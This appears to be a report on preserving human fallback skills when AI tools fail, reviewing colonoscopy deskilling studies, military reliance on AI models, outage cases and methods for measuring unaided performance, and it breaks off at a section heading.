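# Keeping doctors and soldiers able to take over when AI systems fail

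## What a human fallback is and how it can be lost

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to find lesions, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, plan operations and propose targets. Both usually assume that a person can take over if the software fails, but on most days nothing tests that assumption.

Something close to a test took place in Poland, where experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a flexible camera) had a computer-aided detection system, or CADe, on some days and not on others. The system marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Lenharo reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that when the doctors worked without it, as they had for years, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of examinations than before the system arrived.

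In March 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using the AI company Anthropic's models, after a dispute with the company over limits on their military use. Staff had relied on Anthropic's model, Claude, to query large datasets. Some went back to doing this by hand in Microsoft Excel, according to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The official called the change wasteful but did not say how much slower or worse the Excel work was.

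The endoscopists and the staff with their spreadsheets were both serving as a human fallback, meaning people who can do a task to a stated standard when the system that normally does it or helps with it is unavailable or wrong. The standard is the most important part of this definition, because someone will always do something when the system fails. A hospital that has never decided what detection rate it would accept without CADe cannot know whether its staff can serve as a fallback.

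An organisation can lose its fallback in several ways, and the remedies differ. One is deskilling, a fall in the unaided performance of someone who once had the skill, after regular use of AI or other automation. Unaided performance is how well the person does the task with the AI switched off. Automation without AI can also cause deskilling. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

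Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the person used AI throughout training. Examples might include a junior endoscopist who has always had AI draw boxes around possible polyps on the screen, or an analyst who joined a team after it started using Claude and never learned to build a query. A refresher course can restore a skill that someone has lost, but these people would need to learn it for the first time.

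Skill fade is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. It can happen without automation, as it does to a surgeon who takes a year's leave. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It can affect people whose skills are intact, so an endoscopist who is excellent at spotting growths can still miss one that computer-aided detection (CADe) left unmarked.

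Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, finds much the same list in the medical literature: atrophy from disuse, judgement distorted by over-trust, doctors reduced to validating outputs, and trainees who never learn. He himself suggests that doctors may also keep every old skill and find that those skills no longer fit their patients, because molecular tests and algorithms are regrouping patients into categories that cut across the diseases doctors learned to recognise. His argument is philosophical and has no data behind it, but it has a practical implication. If only an algorithm can sort patients into a given risk group, there was never a manual version of the task, and practice cannot create a fallback for it.

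### Taking over and noticing

A human fallback may have to do the task when the system is unavailable, or notice when a running system is wrong. These are quite different abilities, though organisations tend to treat them as one.

When the boxes vanish from the screen or the login stops working, everyone knows that the work is now theirs. To take over, a person needs the whole skill, at working speed. Noticing an error is different because the system is still running, has probably been right all week, and gives no signal that it is wrong. The person needs their own opinion about the right answer, and enough attention and doubt to compare it with the machine's.

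Someone could therefore be able to take over from a system but not to notice its errors. An endoscopist might do very well on days without CADe, but let her eyes follow the boxes whenever it is on, so she can't be relied on to notice what it gets wrong. An analyst may be fluent in Excel and still be unable to recheck several hundred of Claude's answers a day. Other people may be able to notice errors but not take over. A senior doctor who gave up procedures years ago may see at once from the video that the system has marked a harmless fold, though he could no longer steer the camera himself. An officer who knows a district well may spot an absurd result from a query that she could not have written.

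A hospital that tests its doctors with the AI switched off learns how well they can take over, but almost nothing about how well they notice the AI's errors. Noticing an error is of limited use on its own, though, because someone still has to do the work once the error is caught.

### Four ways the system fails its users

An outage is the clearest kind of failure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists several from November 2026. On 11 November, Microsoft 365 went down worldwide. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. The next day, Apple and the hotel company Marriott had trouble, and the National Security Agency (NSA)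 lost an internal network that it uses for classified communication.

There was no evidence that an attack or an AI failure caused these outages. The government and the companies reported no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the incidents, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The closest connection to AI was indirect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on urgent patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and AI had helped to find those flaws.

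An AI tool can be working properly and still become unavailable because a system it depends on fails. Microsoft's outage took down Copilot, its AI assistant, along with email, and a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers can also cut staff off from their AI tools. Planners who count only failures of the AI itself will underestimate how often people have to work without it.

In a silent error, by contrast, the system keeps running but is wrong. CADe gives no warning when it leaves a growth unmarked. One of the contractors in the Air Force Times account complained that Grok, a rival model from xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Such inconsistency is a clue to a silent error, but only a user who happens to ask twice will see it.

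When a supplier or a government withdraws an AI system, it usually gives notice, but the process can be untidy. Three days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon's chief information officer signed a memo allowing exemptions for mission-critical work "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The head of one government contractor thought that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the phase-out. By June the department had completed roughly two-thirds of the move, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told MeriTalk and other trade press. In late August a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, the legal basis for the order, was unlawful, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).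 The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and on 3 September Michael said the designation still stood, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

Throughout, users didn't know whether the tool was being removed, was already gone or was coming back, and some stalled in the hope of a settlement. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the software company that hosts Claude on secure military networks, said that swapping one model for another was simple but rebuilding everything around it was hard. The people who check the outputs presumably have to adjust too, since those who have learned where Claude tends to make mistakes will keep looking there, and its replacement may make different ones.

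Enemy interference is mainly a military problem, and unlike an ordinary outage, it is timed to do the most harm. The US Army is putting new emphasis on maps and compasses because soldiers may not have satellite navigation or radio in a future war (Sampson, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, 2026). The US Marines have also looked at an engineering solution, using networks that would keep AI tools running without the cloud (Tucker, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*, 2026). The two efforts complement each other only up to a point, because a sturdier network makes outages rarer and so gives people fewer occasions to practise without it. A sturdier network also does nothing to stop an enemy from leaving it up and feeding it false data, which causes silent errors.

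### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how a fallback decays. It is about process plants, with a few examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with the designer, who thinks of the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice that means watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

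The skills needed to take over fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice sets it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching may be a novice again, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

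People take over when something has gone wrong, and the situation is then likely to call for unusual actions. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but lack of practice has made him less skilled, and making corrections keeps him busier.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is too late to correct, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". And if the owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes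 them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The first operators of an automated plant are former manual operators who rely on skills they already have. Their successors will not have those skills, which is the problem of never-skilling. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

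Bainbridge's argument fits some uses of AI better than others. The paper is short and rests on a handful of studies, and Bainbridge did not measure anyone's decline over time. The Excel case fits well because Claude did the whole query, so the practice stopped. The endoscopists are a weaker fit. With CADe on, they still steer the camera and look at every image, so they get as much manual practice as ever, though their habit of searching might weaken. CADe is decision support, meaning software that offers a finding or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. For such tools, skill decay needs to be measured rather than assumed. Patients are also no harder to examine on an ordinary day without CADe. Bainbridge's point about rare and difficult cases applies much more strongly in the military, where an enemy who is still attacking may have caused the failure.

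Some doctors expect the worry about lost skills to pass. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, recalled in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) that he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the technology can now handle many of those complications. That is a fair reason not to preserve every old skill, but it depends on the better tool being available, and in an outage it may not be.

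### How much both sectors now use AI, and what health workers fear

Better figures are available for medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February, 72% used at least one kind of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. They used it mostly for reading and paperwork. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The share of doctors who use generative AI at work several times a day also rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and the share of nurses from 16% to 32%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, described the result in Tanner's article: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

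The military figures cover contracts more than users. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. US contracts based on Palantir's Maven system, which supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, could be worth more than $1 billion. The Air Force Times account describes AI tools as essential to the US military for work from targeting to planning. These sources don't show how many soldiers could do that work without AI.

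According to the Wolters Kluwer report, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, a widely repeated statistic that Lenharo cited in *Nature* in June 2026. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses, recruited through online panels, between 11 and 14 March 2026. With samples that small, the gap between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer also has some interest in the result because it sells UpToDate, a clinical reference that competes with general chatbots for doctors' attention. The survey measured concern, so it isn't evidence that anyone has lost a skill.

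Responses also depend on whose skills the question is about. Ipsos asked about deskilling in general, while the American Medical Association asked physicians separately about themselves and about others. In the latter survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about skill loss in current medical students and residents, but only 28% about their own, which suggests that doctors mostly fear never-skilling in the next generation. Physicians early in their careers were more worried about themselves (35%) than those with more than thirty years in practice (21%).

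## Measuring what people can do without the AI

To find out whether doctors' skills have declined, researchers have to switch the AI off and count what doctors get right, because surveys can only record how worried doctors are. Researchers have rarely done this, and most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where endoscopists already count what they find.

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has an ADR of 30%, no matter how many each patient had. Health systems track ADR because patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy. But it measures skill only indirectly, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed and the rate depends heavily on who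 the patients are.

CADe's boxes can raise a doctor's ADR, but only by pointing out growths that the camera already shows.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that Polish endoscopists did worse without CADe after it was installed than they had before, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Four centres installed CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system then turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more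 than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

Before the AI system was installed, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when the system was off, and in 186 of 734 (25.3%) on days when it was on. The 95% confidence interval for the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is very uncertain.

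Detection probably did fall. The rate dropped at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The later patients also included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised the rate, as Budzyń and colleagues point out.

It is much harder to say whether CADe caused the fall, because the study had no control group of centres that went through the same winter without installing it. That winter was unusual because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before installation to 1,382 after it.

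Those extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Their median age was 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences such as age, but not for unrecorded ones. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

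The extra work may also have changed how the doctors behaved. Endoscopists do most of their inspecting while slowly withdrawing the instrument, and a doctor with far more patients might withdraw it faster. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. Hurrying would lower the ADR just as lost skill would, but a hospital would need a different remedy.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also questioned how patients entered the comparison. It is unclear whether randomisation placed every later patient in the AI-off group. Each centre also had almost exactly 200 patients in the first period, which is oddly even for a count of every eligible patient, and the paper does not explain why.

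| Centre | Unaided ADR before CADe | Unaided ADR after CADe | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without AI. But regression should also lift centres that have had an unusually poor three months, and the two low-scoring centres declined slightly. Regression may therefore explain why the falls were so unequal, but it does not easily explain the overall fall unless results across the whole first period were unusually good by chance.

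Five of the 19 endoscopists, all women, account for most of the decline. Their ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the doctors had kept to the earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly two-thirds of them seen by the five women. CADe may do the most harm to the most careful searchers, whose detection rates have further to fall, but a change in the patients at one clinic could produce the same pattern.

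In unaided colonoscopies, the doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to turn into cancer, about as often after the AI was installed as before (63 per 1,000 colonoscopies, compared with 62). This is somewhat reassuring, but there were so few cases that a rise or fall of nearly half would also fit the data.

Even the 25.3% result for AI-on days is ambiguous. It was lower than the doctors' unaided result before installation, although that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

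In December 2025 the journal printed letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title as the original paper. Van de Sande and colleagues suggested that doctors who can rely on CADe to spot polyps may put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They considered this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the matter.

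A lapse of attention is a more plausible explanation than three months with CADe having erased decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the boxes become less motivated and less focused without them, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen while CADe was on. Such a habit might fade fairly soon once the system is gone.

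### After CADe is taken away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Norway, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics before they had CADe, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure doesn't require a laboratory report, but it does rely on the doctor's estimate of size.

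The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe and was still 36.3% after its removal, but most of that lasting gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures.

In the experienced group, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after CADe was removed, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, which is below that interval. The two studies counted different things, but the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland.

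Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked with CADe on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. On average, the experienced Norwegians did their final unaided procedures about four months after their procedures with CADe, so any dip in attention could have passed by then.

An outage affects doctors who were using CADe the day before, so the Polish study is the closer match. If a supplier withdraws the system for good, doctors have time to readjust, as they did in Norway. A hospital's staff could therefore cope well with a permanent withdrawal and still do badly on the first day of an outage.

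There are other possible explanations. CADe did not improve the experienced Norwegians' results even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of these doctors may have been averse to using it. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to depend on it. The Norwegian trial also lacked a control group, which matters most for the less experienced doctors. Their unaided colonoscopies before and after CADe were about 17 months apart on average, and the doctors would probably have improved in that time anyway, so an unchanged result could hide a loss of skill.

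### Three years in Japan

The longest follow-up comes from a single Japanese centre, which put CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers the results from January 2021 to December 2023. It compares 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe to 2,356 without it, matched by propensity score, which pairs patients whose recorded characteristics gave them a similar chance of being in the CADe group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed these 4,712 procedures.

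To see how detection changed over time, they used cumulative summation, or CUSUM. In its simplest form, the analyst picks a target rate and keeps a running total of how far a doctor is ahead of it or behind it:

S = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

Here p is the target, and x is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma in that patient and 0 if not. With a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, and one who finds them in 20 ends at −5. On a graph, the line rises when the doctor is above the target and falls when the doctor is below it. A change of slope therefore shows roughly when performance began to shift, which a comparison of two averages, like the one in Poland, cannot show.

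Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' adenoma detection rate (ADR) during colonoscopies performed without computer-aided detection (CADe). Doctors whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe arrived continued to improve in these unaided procedures. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, calls the result the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It also overstates the strength of CUSUM by calling it independent of sample size. An analyst does not have to fix the number of procedures in advance, but chance still affects the running total. A doctor whose true rate is exactly 25% will typically have a total about four above or below zero after 100 procedures, so a total of −5 would not be unusual.

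There are also reasons to doubt that the finding applies elsewhere. As the editorial notes, the study covered only one centre, the analysis left out beginners, and the research team included developers of the CADe system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may gain or lose skill over three years for reasons unconnected with AI. If a doctor lost some skill through CADe but gained more from three years of practice, the curve would show only the net improvement.

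*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in the same journal in February, pointed out that in the Japanese data, doctors had found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and above without CADe, more growths with severely abnormal cells and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter attributes this to CADe distracting doctors with trivial growths.

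That would be a serious problem, but distraction seems unlikely to explain the difference in cancers. Invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, so a twofold difference may mean that sicker patients more often ended up in the rooms without CADe, despite the matching. Other studies have had mixed results. In a randomised trial reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients with CADe and 7.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which CADe increased the detection of advanced growths from 11.5% to 12.7%.

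The letter is, if anything, reassuring about deskilling specifically, because the unaided doctors were finding the most dangerous lesions. It also gives hospitals a reason to track more than the ADR, which counts a tiny adenoma and a large one the same.

### What CADe adds while it is on

A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if CADe finds enough additional adenomas on ordinary days to outweigh those missed on the rare days without it.

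The largest study of that benefit comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received CADe with 97 that had not yet received it, using records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

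This design also addresses an objection that Budzyń and colleagues raised to earlier trials. They suggested that when the same doctors work both with and without CADe, their unaided results may get worse, which makes CADe look better than it is. The doctors in the Veterans control group worked at facilities without the devices, so CADe is unlikely to have harmed their performance, and the benefit still appeared.

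The study did not measure how well endoscopists performed without CADe after using it, and Dominitz and colleagues say its effect on endoscopists' own skills is still unknown. They also had no record of which procedures doctors performed with CADe switched on. In a survey of 124 participating endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

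Planned days without the system could have supplied the missing data. If the facilities had switched CADe off one day in ten, they would have gathered about 3,500 unaided colonoscopies after installation. That would have been enough to detect a fall of about 2.5 percentage points, though this ignores that results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The agency has since decided to buy CADe for all its facilities, so it will soon have no unexposed doctors for comparison.

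A smaller German trial found no clear benefit. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, randomly assigned 914 patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 7.7. Lux and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a nine-point gain, and later estimated that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm a difference as small as the one they saw.

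The same ten experienced doctors worked in both arms of this trial, so it did record their unaided detection during a period when they were also using AI. But it had no results from before that period, so there is no way to tell whether their unaided rate of 32.9% was normal for them or already a decline.

### Other specialties

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases up to August 2026 for studies of how AI affects diagnosis across medicine. Of the nine main studies he appraised, only the Polish one measured unaided performance after exposure to AI. He selected the studies alone, did not aim to be exhaustive, and missed the Norwegian and Japanese work. Even with those studies added, the before-and-after evidence covers only one procedure. A hospital can learn very little from it about radiologists or pathologists, and even less about doctors who use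 chatbots to work through a diagnosis. No comparable public evidence appears to exist for intelligence analysts or military planners.

There is even less evidence on never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with CADe and some without, and reported better results for those trained with it. With only six people, ordinary differences in talent could easily explain that result. An editorial on the Veterans study, quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warned that CADe could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until they have to work without it.

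### How many procedures it takes to see a decline

The arithmetic makes it very difficult for a hospital to avoid these uncertainties by watching each doctor's unaided ADR and stepping in when it drops.

Suppose that a doctor's true ADR falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as the group's did in Poland. The number of unaided colonoscopies needed in each period to detect the change is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

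where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The answer is about 820, or 825 with a slightly more exact formula. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged 42 unaided colonoscopies each before installation and 34 after it.

The table shows how long it would take to collect enough cases for falls of different sizes, at the pace the Polish doctors and centres worked before they had CADe. It assumes that every colonoscopy is unaided.

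| Fall from an ADR of 28.4% | Colonoscopies needed in each period | Time for one doctor | Time for one centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,430 | 20 years | 4 years |
| 6 points | 825 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 10 points | 280 | 20 months | 4 months |
| 15 points | 115 | 8 months | 2 months |

With only 42 and 34 procedures to compare, a doctor's rate would have to change by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A hospital that acted on smaller changes would reassure some doctors whose skills had declined and alarm others whose skills had not.

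In the Polish study, four doctors appeared to improve. But even if every doctor's true rate had dropped by exactly six points, about a quarter of them would have appeared to improve by chance. The apparent improvement is therefore not good evidence that those four were immune to deskilling or had been doing something right.

Counting every adenoma, instead of recording only whether there was at least one, does not help much, because a few patients have many adenomas and make the average erratic. Detecting the drop in the Polish average from 0.54 to 0.43 adenomas per colonoscopy would take about 1,800 procedures in each period.

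Setting a standard in advance helps. If a department decides that its unaided ADR should be 28.4%, it needs only about 425 procedures to detect that the true rate is 22.4%, because it no longer has to estimate an earlier rate. A preset standard also suits a hospital that already uses CADe and has no reliable figures from before, though the hospital would still have to check that the standard was fair for its mix of patients.

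### Better ways to monitor unaided performance

Pooling results across a department is the easiest improvement. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The hospital would have to schedule enough sessions without AI, and it should choose the dates in advance so that doctors cannot save their easier patients for those days. If a centre like those in Poland turned CADe off one day in five, it would need about five years to collect 825 unaided procedures, or roughly half that if it used a fixed standard. Several hospitals could get an answer sooner by sharing their figures. Pooled data can show that a department has a problem but not which doctors have it, and a good average may hide one doctor whose performance has declined badly.

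Test sets are better for assessing individuals. The hospital collects recorded cases with known answers and asks each doctor to read them without AI. Everyone sees the same patients, so differences in age or illness don't affect the comparison. A test could also show 100 lesions on video in a few sittings, whereas at an adenoma detection rate of 28.4%, it takes about 350 colonoscopies to find 100 patients with an adenoma. Because the answers are known, the hospital can also count the lesions each doctor misses, which it can't do in ordinary practice.

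Radiologists already use such tests, mostly to evaluate software. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants working without AI detected 68.5% of cancers, while junior residents detected 56.9% and senior residents 55.4%. A hospital that repeated a test like this every year could compare each group's scores over time.

However, people may remember cases they have seen before. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read the same chest X-rays in two sessions a month apart, and the analysis did not correct for any effect of repeated exposure. A hospital would do better to draw new cases of similar difficulty from a larger bank. Doctors who score well can still recognise lesions, but they may search less carefully at the end of a long clinic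 than in a test, where they know that they are being assessed and that there are many lesions to find.

In second-reader mode, radiologists interpret a scan before they see the AI's marks. A hospital that stores this first reading has an unaided result for every patient without switching the AI off. According to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, this mode added about 78 seconds per chest scan on average, although the estimate is very imprecise. Radiologists may also be less careful when they know the AI will check the scan. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected help from AI. Endoscopists cannot easily work this way because the bowel passes in front of the camera only once. A second person would have to watch the CADe screen and speak up after the doctor has moved on.

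Simulators are best suited to testing hand skills. A simulator can show whether an endoscopist steers the camera behind a fold, which a video test cannot, and it can give everyone the same virtual patient. It can also present rare emergencies on demand. Before relying on the scores, a hospital should check that doctors who do well on the simulator also find more adenomas in real patients.

For the armed forces, test sets and simulators are probably the only practical choices. An analyst's everyday work has no equivalent of the ADR, and it can take months to learn whether an assessment was right, if anyone ever does. But a unit could test its analysts on problems from old datasets whose answers it already knows. For instance, the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel could have answered a fixed set of queries with Claude and a similar set without it, and their managers could have compared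 the errors and the time taken.

### A trial that could settle it for colonoscopy

Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with CADe and another without it, in random order. Such a trial would need additional features to distinguish between the explanations the Polish study left open.

A trial would start by recording the unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) of endoscopists who have not regularly used computer-aided detection (CADe). After several months, half of them, chosen at random, would begin using CADe while the rest continued without it. Both groups should work in the same clinics over the same months, so that an event like the suspension of Polish screening would affect them equally. While the first group used CADe, the researchers would switch it off on randomly chosen days to measure what happens in an outage. After perhaps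 a year, the groups would swap. The researchers would then measure whether the doctors who gave up CADe regained any lost performance, and how quickly.

If a loss of skill lasts, doctors who use CADe first will carry that loss into their period without it, and a simple comparison of the two periods would understate the damage. The main test of deskilling should therefore use data from the first half of the trial, before anyone swaps, and the second half should be used to measure recovery.

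The researchers would also have to record withdrawal times, the reason for each examination and the size and type of every lesion, including the flat serrated growths that the Polish ADR left out. Endoscopists would know whether CADe was on, but the pathologists who examine the tissue would not need to. Video of the unaided procedures would be especially useful because independent reviewers could check whether the doctor overlooked a polyp that was on the screen or never brought it into view. More overlooked polyps would suggest less careful searching, while more unexposed bowel would suggest hurried or clumsy handling of the instrument.

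Such a trial would have to be large. Because it compares the change in one group with the change in another, detecting a six-point difference would take about 1,650 unaided colonoscopies per group in each period, or 6,600 in total before the swap. The analysis would also have to account for similar results from the same doctor, which would raise the number further. Four clinics the size of the Polish ones would need more than two years just to perform that many colonoscopies. A large health system could do it much faster if it started before installing CADe everywhere.

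## Testing whether people notice when the AI is wrong

To find out whether a doctor would notice the AI's errors, testers have to show her wrong answers from the AI and count how many she rejects. Tests with the AI switched off cannot measure this.

The tester picks cases with known answers and makes the system's advice wrong in some of them. The participants, or a similar group, also work on such cases with correct advice and with no advice. Comparing wrong advice with correct advice shows how closely people's accuracy follows the system's. Comparing wrong advice with no advice shows whether the system made people less accurate than they would be alone. Many experiments leave out the cases with no advice, which can make wrong advice look more harmful than it is.

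*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors made the same mistakes as an AI assistant with and without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant suggested diagnoses on the screen in some consultations and ran hidden in the background in the others. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who couldn't see them still gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because hard cases mislead both doctors and software. Only the remaining 17 points could come from seeing the advice, and even that difference could be due to chance.

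People make errors of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Most of the experiments below test only for errors of commission.

### Following wrong advice

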